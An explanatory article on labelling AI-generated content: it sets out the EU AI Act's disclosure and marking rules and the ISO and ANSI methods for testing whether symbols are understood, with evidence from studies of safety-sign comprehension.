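# Symbols that tell people content came from AI: how to design them and test whether they are understood

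## What is a symbol for AI-made content meant to tell people?

A symbol for AI-made content is a small mark placed on or beside an image, video, sound recording or text to let people know that AI produced or altered it. For example, an estate agent might photograph an empty apartment and use AI to add a sofa, a rug and a lamp. The European Commission's web page *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* includes an AI-furnished apartment among its examples. For such a picture, it offers a mark with the letters "AI" and the word "MODIFIED", which the agent can put in a corner of the image. Anyone can download that mark and two others from the page: one for content that AI made entirely, and a basic one with only the letters "AI".

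A buyer who notices the symbol on a picture in an apartment listing may take it as a note on how the picture was made, or as a warning that the listing misdescribes the apartment.

### Symbols and their referents

People who design and test warning signs use the term *graphical symbol* for a figure that conveys a particular meaning without relying on language. The idea or object it stands for is its *referent*. On a mountain road sign, the drawing of stones tumbling down a slope is the symbol, and the danger of falling rocks is the referent. People can see a symbol clearly and still think of the wrong referent, or of none at all.

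Symbols differ in how easily people can work out their meaning from the drawing. Some resemble what they stand for, as the falling-rocks sign does, so a driver who has never seen the sign has some clue to its meaning. Others show something connected with what they stand for. A flame on a canister means that the contents catch fire easily, and the viewer has to infer this from a picture of fire. Other symbols have to be learned. Radiation is invisible, so the radiation trefoil, three blades around a small disc, cannot look like it, and nobody could work out the meaning from the shape alone. The same drawing can also work differently for different people. The floppy disk that stands for "save" suggests storage to anyone who once used such disks, but younger people have to learn what it means.

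It is hard to draw a symbol that resembles or suggests "made with AI". The phrase means that a program produced some or all of a picture, and that event has no typical appearance. Software has no shape to draw, and a living room furnished by AI looks like any other living room. A flame on a canister can show that its contents are flammable because fire is the visible consequence of flammability, but AI origin has no comparable visible consequence.

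A robot's head or a computer chip would suggest AI, but not how AI is involved. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers several situations in which people must be told about AI, such as when a chatbot is answering them, a camera system is reading their emotions or sorting them by age, or AI made the picture they are looking at. Either symbol could stand for any of these. The EU icons use the letters "AI" instead, which makes them closer to a short word than to a graphical symbol in the strict sense.

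### Four messages in one mark

People may take a single mark to mean any of four things: that AI was involved, how much of the work it did, whether the content is true, or whether someone has checked it. For the apartment, the letters "AI" alone indicate only that AI was involved. The same letters could equally label a picture of a building that does not exist.

The EU tries to tell people how large a part AI played by using the words "GENERATED" and "MODIFIED", though the line between the two is hard to draw. *Virtual Stage Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the property listing service NorthstarMLS, says agents should disclose an AI-enhanced or virtually furnished photograph in its caption or on the picture itself. They should also supply at least one unaltered "before" image of every room they have changed, so that buyers can see what AI added, which a small symbol could not show them.

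A symbol for AI-made content most easily misleads people about whether the content is true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish authenticity, which is whether content is what it purports to be in its source or the way it came about, from truthfulness, which is whether what it represents is correct. One of the examples is a video in which a realistic synthetic double of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The video counts as a deepfake, the legal term for realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that could pass for real, even if every figure in the speech is right. A genuine photograph with a false caption also deceives people, but it should not carry an AI label.

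Six independent experts who drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary rulebook from June 2026, say that labels are meant to tell people that content is artificial, or what part AI played in altering it. They say labels are not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content". The law makes these two things hard to separate in practice. Only content that could give a false impression counts as a deepfake, so the compulsory label is required mainly on material that could mislead. A viewer can reasonably treat the label as a reason for caution, though she would be wrong to read it as "false".

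A symbol might also tell people whether someone has checked the content, but a label on text does not reliably show this. Under the EU rules, an AI-written article on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A reader who knew this could infer from a label that nobody had checked the article, but publishers may also label articles when they don't have to. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, reported in *The EU's AI Content Labels* (2026) that it was adding the "modified" icon to its own website, although it believed the law did not require this. A missing label does not show that a human wrote the text either, because an editor may have approved an AI-written article.

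### What EU law requires

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. It places the duty to disclose on *deployers*, meaning the companies, public bodies and individual professionals who use an AI system under their own authority. The duty covers deepfakes and certain texts.

Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, animal, object, place or event, and that is liable to mislead someone into thinking it is authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a convincing picture of an invented person qualifies, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The test is how the foreseeable audience would perceive the content, regardless of what the deployer intended. If that audience includes children or elderly people, content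 that would fool only them may still be a deepfake. Minor edits, such as correcting colours or removing a passer-by from the background, normally fall outside the definition, though heavier changes to the background of a news photograph may not.

Under these tests, two pictures that look much the same may be treated differently. In June 2026 EuroCommerce (2026), which represents retailers, objected that the draft guidelines could cover harmless marketing, such as a living room generated to show off a sofa. The final guidelines don't require a label when a real product is shown against an AI-generated background, as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the product. By that reasoning, an advertisement for a real sofa needs no label if only the living room around it is AI-generated. But an advertisement for an apartment does need one if it shows the real living room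 with an AI-generated sofa, according to an example from the European Commission.

The duty for text is narrower and applies only when someone publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision qualifies, but a fantasy novel does not, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

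There are three main exceptions:

- **Law enforcement.** No disclosure is necessary where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.
- **Art, satire and fiction.** Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work. The Code's suggestions include film credits and exhibition leaflets. If a work is both creative and informative, the European Commission gives priority to its informative side and the ordinary rule applies.
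- **Reviewed text.** A competent person must have examined the substance, which includes checking the facts, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility. A spelling check is not enough, and any substantive rewriting by AI after the editor's approval brings the duty back.

Article 50(4) also does not cover much AI-made material because of who made it or when. Someone who creates a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing labels. Deepfakes from before 2 August 2026 do not have to be labelled retroactively. People will therefore see plenty of AI content that is lawfully unlabelled, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is a real photograph.

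Article 50(5) requires that the information reach people in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first exposure to the content, and meet the accessibility rules that apply. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from other information and the surroundings. A notice in the terms of use or beneath layers of menus does not meet this standard. Each viewer has their own first exposure, so a disclosure that only the first audience saw is not enough for later ones. If the audience foreseeably includes children or people with disabilities, they must also be able to understand the information easily. Article 50(5) does not specify how many people must understand a mark, whereas engineers test safety symbols against explicit pass thresholds.

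The EU icons are optional, but disclosure is compulsory, and using an icon does not by itself prove compliance. Failing to disclose can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act.

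### Visible labels and machine-readable marking

A visible label tells people that content came from AI, while a machine-readable marking lets software detect it. Article 50(2) requires the marking from *providers*, the organisations that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own name. In the apartment case, the company behind the furnishing program must mark the image file, and the estate agent must make sure buyers can see a disclosure. The agent cannot rely on the company's marking, because buyers would need a special tool to find it.

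The European Commission's Code generally calls for providers to mark content in two layers. One is metadata, a record attached to the file of whether AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The other is a watermark, which in the Code means a signal within the pixels or sound samples that people cannot perceive but software can still recover after someone alters the file. (In everyday speech, a watermark is often a visible logo across a photograph.) Plain text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata, so it can only be marked with a watermark. Even a watermark is often unreliable for passages of fewer than about 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

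Marking also covers far more content than labelling does. It applies to most synthetic images, audio, video and text, whether or not they could deceive anyone, with exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the original. The European Commission gives the example of a family that uses AI to put deepfakes on a personal Christmas card. The provider must mark the images, but the family does not have to label them because its use is private. Providers must make a means of detection available so that people can check a file, but they need not record its full provenance, meaning where it came from and how it changed. Large platforms can also read the markings and use them to add visible labels. AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, but the duty to label deepfakes had no transition period.

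## How do researchers test whether a symbol is understood?

Researchers test a symbol by showing it to people without explaining it and asking what they think it means. They then compare the share of correct answers with a pass mark. Most of the rules for these tests come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The rules are meant for public signs and hazard warnings, but researchers could use them to test a symbol for AI-made content.

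ISO's method is ISO 9186, first published as *Procedures for the development and testing of public information symbols* (1989) and revised in 2001, 2007 and 2014. The 2014 edition is still in force, but a draft of its successor, *Graphical symbols* (2026), was open for public comment until 6 November 2026.

### Defining the message and collecting designs

ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001) covers the process from requesting a new symbol to adopting it. The applicant starts by writing down the referent, the symbol's purpose and where people will see it. The applicant also lists any *excluded functions*, which are related meanings that the symbol must not convey. For example, a symbol for "bath" should not suggest a shower or a swimming pool.

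For the mark on the AI-furnished apartment, the referent might be "AI altered this picture". The excluded functions could include "AI made the whole picture", "the advertisement is dishonest" and "someone has checked this picture". Listing these makes the applicant decide before the test which readings count as mistakes.

ISO also expects applicants to consider whether they need a symbol at all. Its 1989 application form lists several reasons for choosing one, such as the need to inform people who do not speak the local language or to have people react at a glance. The language reason applies well to AI labels, because a picture posted in one country can quickly reach people in many others. The need for a quick reaction applies less well, since a buyer looking at apartments has time to read a sentence.

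The applicant then collects as many existing designs, or *variants*, as possible and commissions new ones if there are too few. If two variants look nearly the same, only one goes into the test. The applicant also drops any variant that closely resembles an existing international symbol, because people would confuse the two. Finally, the applicant checks that nobody holds a copyright or trademark on the remaining variants.

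### Estimating how many people would understand

If there are four or more variants, the 2001 procedure continues with a *comprehensibility judgement test*. Before seeing the designs, each respondent gets a card that states the referent, its function, where the symbol will appear and any excluded functions. They then get a sheet showing all the variants in a circle, and under each one they write "the percentage of the population that you expect would understand this meaning". ISO requires at least 50 respondents in each of at least two countries, preferably with different cultural backgrounds, such as one in Europe and one in Asia.

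The tester averages the estimates for each variant and combines the results from all the countries. A variant that scores above an acceptance mark can become the standard symbol without further testing. If no variant reaches that mark but some exceed a lower one, those variants go to a comprehension test. If none exceeds the lower mark, the applicant needs new designs. The 2001 text does not give the two marks, which applicants could get from the committee's secretary. *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements*, a randomised trial, treated an estimate below 47% as a failure and one above 87% as good enough. The researchers considered estimates in between too unreliable to rely on without a comprehension test.

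This method takes little work, because one person can judge many designs in a few minutes and nobody has to interpret written answers. Its weakness is that respondents already know what each symbol is meant to mean. Someone who has just read that the letters "AI" mean "AI altered this picture" may find it hard to imagine that others would take them for a chatbot button.

ISO has changed how much it relies on such judgements. In 1989 it had respondents rank the designs from most to least appropriate, which shows which design is best but not whether it is good enough. In 2001 it introduced percentage estimates, which could be compared with a fixed mark, so it let a symbol pass on estimates alone. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2007) used the estimates mainly to narrow down the designs before the comprehension test, although applicants could still stop after the estimates. ISO's *Graphical symbols*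 (2014) removed the judgement test, so respondents now have to work out the meaning for themselves.

### Asking people what a symbol means

In the comprehension test, each page shows one symbol with a short description of where people would see it, such as "at an airport". Respondents answer the question "What do you think this symbol means?" in their own words, or write "Don't know" if they have no idea. If a symbol calls for action, the tester can add a question about what to do in response.

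ISO changed the wording of that extra question. In 2001 and 2007, testers asked people what action they *would* take, and since 2014 they have asked what action people *should* take. Someone may know that a sign forbids smoking and light a cigarette anyway, so the newer wording comes closer to measuring understanding. With an AI label, it is hard to say what the right action would be. A buyer who understood the mark might ask for the unaltered photograph, or might not care about the sofa and do nothing.

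Each respondent sees only one variant per referent, because a second drawing of the same thing could give away the meaning of the first. The booklets present the symbols in different random orders. In 2001 ISO allowed up to 20 referents in a booklet, and it later lowered the limit to 15. People who have judged designs for a referent may not take the comprehension test for it, because they would already know the answer.

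ISO has reduced the number of respondents it requires. In 1989 it asked for at least 100 people in each of at least four countries. In 2001 it reduced the minimum to three countries. By 2007 it required 50 people per country and left the number of countries to the applicant, although a standards body could insist on a minimum. With 50 people, each answer changes a country's score by two percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a narrow pass from a narrow failure.

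Respondents should resemble the symbol's future users. ISO lists age, sex, education, cultural or ethnic background and, where relevant, physical ability, and asks testers of safety symbols to take particular care to include vulnerable people. But the youngest age group on its form starts at 15, so a test of an AI label that children are likely to see would need younger respondents.

Two other changes make the procedure more suitable for labels on screens. In 2007 ISO allowed testing over the internet only under supervision. Its 2014 text allows it more generally and adds a question about whether the symbol and text are clearly legible on the respondent's screen. Since 2007, ISO has also recommended showing a symbol at its real size if people will normally see it smaller than 28 mm. Most marks in the corner of a picture on a phone are smaller than that.

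The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), a US document, describes one such test. The test's designers had redrawn the symbols for 40 safety messages and wanted to know whether the new drawings worked better than the old ones. They showed the old set to one group and the new set to another, because an earlier test with only 25 symbols had taken about an hour and they expected people shown all 80 drawings to get bored and stop paying attention. Participants worked in small groups at their own pace.

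Before the test, the administrator reads a script aloud. For a symbol showing a hand caught in gears, the script gives "gears and hand", with "be careful" as the action, as an example of a poor answer. This describes the drawing but doesn't show that the person understood the danger. A good answer explains that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hand away from the machine. The administrator also tells people to make an "educated guess" if they are unsure, and reassures them that the test is assessing the symbols, not them.

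That instruction to guess differs from ISO's, which tells people to write "Don't know" if they cannot assign a meaning. Guessing can raise the number of correct answers, but it can also reveal dangerous misreadings that cautious people would not otherwise report. Scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the same symbol.

### Sorting and scoring the answers

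Open answers come in many wordings, so someone has to decide which ones are correct. In 1989 ISO gave this job to three judges, who first worked independently and sorted every answer into one of seven categories:

1. Correct understanding is certain.
2. Correct understanding is likely.
3. Correct understanding is marginally likely.
4. The answer is the opposite of the intended meaning.
5. The answer is wrong.
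6. The person answered "Don't know".
7. The person gave no answer.

If the judges disagreed, they tried to reach an agreement, and if they couldn't, the majority decided. The *comprehension score* was the percentage of answers in categories 1 and 2 combined. If two variants had the same score, the one with fewer answers in category 5 won.

The table below applies these categories to the letters "AI" in the corner of an apartment photograph. The intended meaning is "AI made or altered this picture". **All the answers and numbers are invented** to show how the scoring works and are not evidence about how people read the EU icons.

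| Invented answer | People out of 100 | 1989 category |
|---|---|---|
| "A computer program made or changed this photo" | 41 | 1 (certain) |
| "Something in the photo is AI" | 18 | 2 (likely) |
| "AI" | 10 | 3 (marginally likely) |
| "AI has checked that this is a genuine photo" | 6 | 4 (opposite) |
| "Tap here to ask a chatbot about the flat" | 9 | 5 (wrong) |
| "This flat does not exist" | 6 | 5 (wrong) |
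| "Don't know" | 7 | 6 |
| No answer | 3 | 7 |

The comprehension score is 41 + 18 = 59%, so the label fails ISO's 1989 pass mark of "more than 66%". For less important referents, ISO allowed testers to add category 3, which would raise the total to 69% and let the label pass. The result would therefore depend on whether someone considered the label's message important, and on how the judges classified the answers of the ten people who wrote only "AI". Like "gears and hand", that answer repeats what is on the page and may or may not reflect understanding.

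In 2007 ISO simplified the scoring by removing the degrees of likely understanding. An answer is correct (category 1) or wrong (category 2), with separate categories for "Don't know" and no answer. Wrong answers that state the opposite of the intended meaning go into subcategory 2b, because such mistakes matter most when safety is at stake. One person in each country sorts the answers, and this person cannot be a respondent or the one who submitted the symbol.

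This is faster, but the result depends more on one person's judgement. With the invented answers above, a strict categorizer might accept only the first row and report 41%, while a lenient one might accept the first three and report 69%. Applicants can reduce this problem by specifying acceptable answers beforehand, as ISO asks. Keeping the full list of answers also helps designers see what went wrong. If nine people expected a chatbot, for example, designers would have a reason to make the mark look less like a button.

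### Where the pass marks come from

Researchers often say that ISO requires 67% of people to understand a symbol, but they cite different standards for the figure. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, a study of the symbols on malaria tests, cites the 1984 version of ISO 3864, a standard on safety colours and safety signs. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* also cites ISO 3864. *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* gives the figure as 66.7% and cites ISO 9186-1, while *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers* gives 67% and cites the 2014 edition of ISO 9186-1.

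In the 2014 edition, however, ISO leaves the required score to the body asked to adopt the symbol. The earlier figure of "more than 66%" appears in the 1989 edition, where ISO told testers to apply it strictly to safety symbols. Most likely, a threshold of about two-thirds entered ISO's standards in the 1980s, and researchers kept citing it after ISO removed it from the testing method.

The difference between 66%, 66.7% and 67% seldom matters, but a symbol that 266 of 400 people (66.5%) understand would pass under the 1989 rule and fail under the other two versions. Averaging across countries matters more. In 1989 ISO applied the pass mark to the combined results, so a symbol that 80% of people understood in three countries and only 30% in a fourth would pass with an average of 67.5%, if the samples were of equal size.

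The US standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, is stricter. Its 1991 draft recommended at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% *critical confusions*, according to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*. A critical confusion is a misreading that could lead to harm, such as taking a symbol to mean the opposite of what its designers intended. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* reports that the 2022 edition still uses the 85% mark.

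The limit on critical confusions distinguishes between symbols that are understood equally often but misunderstood in different ways. If 86% of people understand each of two symbols, but the other 14% write "Don't know" for one and give the opposite meaning for the other, only the first passes. The invented AI mark would fail on comprehension, with 59% correct. It would also fail on critical confusions if the 6% who took it as proof of a genuine photograph are counted as critically confused, which is a matter of judgement. Their mistake is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could lead a buyer to travel a long way to see an apartment.

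The US designers did not expect every symbol to reach 85%. They named "radiation", "biohazard", "radio frequency" and "laser" as very unlikely to do so, at least among the general population. These hazards are unfamiliar in many places and may have no concrete form that an artist could draw. AI also has no concrete form to draw. It is much better known than biohazards, but people may not be familiar with the more specific idea that AI changed part of a photograph.

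Some researchers use lower pass marks. The malaria test study added a second pass mark of 50%, following earlier work on pictures that explain how to take medicines. A claim that a symbol "passed" therefore means little unless it comes with the pass mark, the type of question and the scoring rules.

### Open answers and multiple choice

Open answers take a long time to write and score, so researchers often give people a list of possible meanings instead. Wolff and Wogalter (1998) compared the two approaches in *Comprehension of Pictorial Symbols*. They gave some people an open question and others a multiple-choice test with either plausible or less plausible wrong options. They also varied whether people saw a photograph of the kind of place where the symbol would normally appear.

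The type of test and the photographs affected the scores, and implausible wrong options inflated them. People can often rule out the wrong options without knowing what the symbol means. For example, if the options for an "AI" mark were "AI altered this picture", "no smoking", "lift" and "low battery", almost everyone would choose correctly. It would be much harder to choose between "AI altered this picture", "AI made the whole picture", "AI has checked this picture" and "ask our AI assistant". These are also the readings a designer most needs to know about.

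Absurd wrong options can raise a symbol's score considerably. Suppose that 40% of people understand a symbol and the rest guess among four options. If all the options seem equally likely, a quarter of the guessers will be right and the score will be 55%. If two of the wrong options are obviously absurd, half of the guessers will be right and the score will be 70%, which passes the 67% mark although only 40% of people understood the symbol.

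Researchers can make a multiple-choice test harder by first running a small open-ended test and using its most common mistakes as the wrong options. Scoring stays quick and consistent, but the test still cannot reveal a misreading that isn't on the list, and it shows people a correct meaning they might never have thought of.

Some studies nevertheless apply the pass marks for open answers to easier tasks. In *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale*, participants matched ten drawings of visual disturbances, such as double vision, with short descriptions in simple English. Among specialists, all ten drawings reached both the 67% and 85% marks. Among people without specialist training, three reached both, five reached only 67% and two reached neither. The successful drawings might have scored lower if participants had had to describe the disturbances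 themselves. A matching task may be good enough for a scale whose users will always see the drawing and the description together. But people who see an EU icon get at most the word "MODIFIED" or "GENERATED" to help them, without a list of possible meanings to choose from.

### Showing the symbol in context

People rarely see a symbol in isolation, and the surroundings rule out many meanings. A flame might stand for a campsite on a blank page, but hardly on a gas canister. ISO therefore tells testers to describe the setting. In 2001 it suggested doing this with a few words next to the symbol. By 2014 it preferred a photograph of the sign in place, and warned that the photograph must not reveal the symbol's meaning.

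This warning is hard to follow for AI labels, because the label refers to the picture around it. If the sofa in the apartment photograph casts no shadow, respondents may notice this and guess that "AI" refers to the furniture. The test would then partly measure how easily people can spot a fake. A more realistic sofa would make the test fairer and closer to the case in which viewers most need the label.

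The same mark may also score differently in different places. The letters "AI" beside a search box suggest a function that people can use, but in the corner of a news photograph they are more likely to suggest something about the photograph. Testers would need to try the mark in several settings, because a regulator could not tell from its score in one how well it works in the others.

Colours and shapes can also provide context. If they are part of a code, ISO requires testers to explain it in the instructions, for instance that a yellow background means a warning and a red ring with a diagonal bar means a prohibition. A tester who followed this rule for an AI mark on a yellow background would tell respondents that the mark was a warning. This would encourage them to read it as a comment on trustworthiness, which the drafters of the EU Code wanted to avoid.

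### Testing whether people can see the parts

A symbol can fail because people do not recognise what is in the drawing. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2008), part 2 of the standard, describes a separate test for this. Respondents name or describe the things they see in the symbol, but don't have to say what it means. In the example, a "lost and found" sign shows a question mark, a glove and an umbrella. Seeing the glove as a hand counts as an error, but describing the umbrella's shape accurately without naming it counts as correct. The result is the percentage of people who identify every element.

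In the test, respondents sit two metres from the printed symbol in dim, constant light and view it in at least two sizes. The larger size shows whether people can recognise the symbol's elements at all, and the smaller one shows whether they still can at the smallest size in which the symbol will be used. The smallest size on ISO's standard list is 10 mm, which at two metres looks about as large as a 2 mm mark on a phone held 40 cm away.

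The results help designers decide what to change. If people recognise the glove and the umbrella but think the sign points to a shop, the designers need a different idea. If they can't make out the glove, a clearer drawing may be enough. Letters can also be hard to make out. In many typefaces a capital "I" looks like a small "l", so a viewer might read "AI" as the name "Al". An ordinary comprehension test would record only a wrong answer or a "Don't know".

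### Testing symbols for unfamiliar ideas

The usual comprehension test also gives misleading results if people have never heard of the referent, because they may answer "Don't know" even if the drawing is good. ISO therefore added part 3, *Graphical symbols* (2014), for specialised referents, such as the controls on a machine that only trained staff operate.

In the test, respondents first learn about the referents, without seeing the symbols, and must show they are familiar with them. Then they see each symbol with a list of the referents and choose the one it stands for. Every question includes the option "none of these", which is the correct answer for some symbols, so respondents cannot answer by elimination.

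Part 3 could be useful for an AI symbol that distinguishes fully AI-generated pictures from AI-modified ones, a difference many people may not have thought about. Researchers could explain the difference, check that people had understood it, and then ask them to match each mark with the right category. If people failed even then, the marks would be at fault. If they succeeded, it would still be unclear whether the general public, who get no such explanation, would understand the marks. The open question in part 1 is closer to the public's situation.

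## Which safety symbols do people understand, and why?

The share of people who understand a safety symbol ranges from nearly everyone to nobody, even among people from one country who take the same test. Symbols for familiar objects and actions, such as a hard hat or a crossed-out cigarette, usually do well. Symbols for invisible hazards, such as radiation and germs, usually do badly unless people have learned them. AI origin is also invisible, so these symbols are the better guide to how well people might understand an AI mark.

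### A test with American workers

One of the most detailed tests comes from the US National Bureau of Standards. In *Symbols for Industrial Safety*, Collins, Lerner and Pierman (1982) chose 87 drawings for 33 workplace messages and asked 222 industrial workers to write down what the drawings meant. Most workers saw only one drawing per message, so about 90 people defined each drawing. Another 78 people without factory experience took a similar test.

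Three judges marked the answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. They marked "hard hat" as only partly correct for a sign that means "wear a hard hat", and did the same for answers that were too general or too narrow. The table shows the workers' results for some of the symbols.

| Symbol and intended meaning | Fully correct | Fully or partly correct | Frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
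| Crossed-out cigarette: no smoking | 97% | 98% | None |
| Head with glasses: wear eye protection | 88% | 100% | None |
| Cross: first aid | 83% | 87% | "Crossroads" |
| Hand caught in gears: entanglement | 77% | 94% | "Machinery in use" |
| Skull and crossbones: poison | 75% | 76% | "Danger" |
| Trefoil: radiation | 59% | 66% | "Fan" or "blades" |
| Flame: flammable | 52% | 66% | "Fire" or "open flames" |
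| Exclamation mark: general warning | 51% | 56% | "Stop" |
| Lightning bolt: electrical hazard | 48% | 64% | "Lightning" |
| Laser symbol | 1% | 25% | "Radiation" |
| Biohazard symbol | 0% | 1% | "Radiation" |

The workers knew that the signs came from industrial workplaces but got no hint about where each one would be posted. The researchers called this a "worst case", so people might do better on a real factory floor. The missing context is unlikely to explain the biohazard result, because more than half of the workers who saw that symbol could not suggest any meaning.

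The workers did best on "no smoking" and "no open flame". All five drawings for these two messages scored above 90% when the judges counted partly correct answers. Most symbols for protective equipment also did well. For the head, eyes, ears, hands and feet, at least one drawing each reached 85% by the same measure, but none of the three drawings of breathing masks scored above 73%. Messages about exits were much harder to understand. The best of three drawings for "no exit" reached only 59%, and many people took it to mean "no entry".

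The workers also chose the drawing they thought conveyed each message best. They usually picked the one that the most people had understood, but for foot protection 61% chose a drawing of someone putting on a boot, which only 57% had fully understood. Only 14% chose an alternative that 83% had understood. Asking people which mark they prefer therefore cannot replace a comprehension test.

Other American tests gave similar results. *Use of Hazard Pictorials/Symbols in the Minerals Industry* (Collins, 1983) tested symbols for 40 messages with 267 miners, and the symbols for lasers, radiation, flammable materials and general warnings again scored below 85%. *The Assessment of Safety Symbol Understandability by Different Testing Methods* (Lerner and Collins, 1980) tested symbols for fire extinguishers and fire hoses, and its participants scored about the same on both as the workers in the 1982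 test.

### Chemical hazard pictograms and other recent tests

Chemical containers in many countries now carry pictograms from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations labelling scheme. The pictograms include a flame for flammable substances and a skull for acute poisons.

*Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* reports how well 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran understood 11 such signs in 2022. The study used the 85% pass mark, and only two signs reached it: "flammable" and "harmful to the environment", both with 88%. The signs for corrosive and toxic substances each scored 78%, and the one for explosives scored 71%. "Gas under pressure" reached only 38% and "skin irritant" 25%. (These two totals may be too low, because the numbers for the individual hospitals add up to 44% for each sign.)

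The cleaners' scores also varied widely between hospitals in the same city. All 18 cleaners at one hospital understood the explosion sign, but only 5 of 15 did at another. Differences in training could explain this, although a few people can change the result in groups this small.

*Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* reports that, of 12 warning symbols, only the skull (81%), the flame (61%) and the explosion (54%) were clear to more than half of South African workers who regularly handled chemicals. In a separate study of 115 South African farm workers, more than half understood only one of ten pesticide pictograms, "wear gloves" (75%). About half of the farm workers did not know that pesticide labels had pictograms, so a test that shows people a symbol can overestimate how many will learn anything from it in daily life.

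In the largest recent test, 987 health workers in Pakistan answered an online form about 19 safety signs. *Understanding the awareness of health and safety signs amongst health care workers* reports that they understood 42% of the signs on average. First aid did best, at 76%, and warning signs did worst as a group. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, Celal Gungor found that 139 Turkish factory workers scored 87% on prohibition signs but only 53% on warning signs, even though they could choose from four possible meanings. A prohibition sign usually shows the forbidden act, such as running, whereas a warning sign often has to represent something that has not happened yet.

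### Concrete pictures

Researchers have tried to identify what well-understood symbols have in common. *Measuring symbol and icon characteristics* (McDougall, Curry and de Bruijn, 1999) describes several characteristics that other researchers have since used. A symbol is *concrete* if it depicts objects, places or people that viewers know from the real world. Its *semantic distance* is the gap between what it shows and what it stands for. Other characteristics include familiarity, visual complexity and how meaningful the symbol seems.

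*A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* gives correlations between such characteristics and how well people understand five types of safety sign. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.

| Characteristic | Correlation for warning signs | Range across the five types |
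|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.81 |
| Concreteness | 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.69 |
| Semantic closeness | 0.60 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Simplicity | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

Many tests have found that concrete pictures are easier to understand. Mayer and Laux (1989), in *Recognizability and Effectiveness of Warning Symbols and Pictorials*, showed 16 pictograms to 139 people and found that pictures of simple, clearly identifiable hazards or protective equipment were generally easier to identify than symbols. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) also recommends representational road signs with few details, based on a study with older drivers.

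However, concrete symbols often have easier messages. A hard hat is easy both to draw and to understand, so comparing it with the radiation trefoil is weak evidence about drawing style. Comparisons between drawings of the same message are more convincing. Collins and colleagues tested three drawings for "overhead hazard". For an abstract one, 3% of answers were fully or partly correct, compared with 95% for one of an object falling on a person. For entanglement in machinery, the scores were 36% for an abstract drawing and 94% for a drawing of a hand in gears.

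There is strong evidence that concrete pictures help, but they can also fail. One of the drawings for "corrosive" showed a bandaged hand. Only 1% of the workers got its meaning fully right. Many easily recognised the hand and the bandage but thought the drawing stood for first aid.

### The step from the drawing to its meaning

The bandaged hand failed because viewers had to infer an injury from the bandage, and then infer that a chemical had caused it. People instead took the bandage to mean first aid, which is a much more direct association. Similarly, a flame made many workers think of a fire already burning rather than something that could catch fire.

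Signs with gas cylinders have the same problem. The GHS sign for gas under pressure shows a cylinder, which hospital workers are likely to know, but it was one of the hardest signs for the cleaners in Tehran to understand. In the Pakistani test, a sign with a gas cylinder got the lowest score, 7.5%. The danger comes from the pressure inside the cylinder, which the drawing does not show.

Semantic distance has been tested on its own less often than concreteness, and its correlation with comprehension varies widely between types of sign. Its importance may also depend on experience. Isherwood, McDougall and Curry (2007), in *Icon identification in context*, studied how quickly and accurately people identify icons, and concluded that semantic distance and familiarity matter as well as concreteness. How much they matter depends on how often people see the icon. An AI mark would be rare at first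 and might become common, so an early test might not predict well how people will read it years later.

### Showing the consequence

A symbol can show a dangerous object or what the object does to people. Collins and colleagues tested both kinds for machinery. Workers' answers were fully or partly correct 83% of the time for gears alone and 94% for gears with a hand in them. With the gears alone, 15% of the workers thought the sign meant only that machinery was in use, compared with 1% with the hand. For electrical hazards, a hand touching a wire scored 97% and a lightning bolt scored 64%. Mayer and Laux found that pictures of an injured hand did better than pictures of an injured whole person, so a consequence may be clearer when it fills the drawing.

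Adding a person to a symbol does not always make it easier to understand. People understood the hard hat on its own slightly better than a drawing of someone putting one on. The picture of an object falling on a person made 44% of the workers think of wearing a hard hat, which is useful but would not protect them from a heavy crane load.

The evidence that symbols should show a hazard's consequences is weaker than the evidence that they should use concrete pictures. It comes from a few drawings that also differed in other ways, and the advantage was mostly for hazards that cause a visible injury. AI origin causes no visible injury to draw, and a drawing of a disappointed buyer would make the symbol an accusation instead of a statement about how the labelled picture was made.

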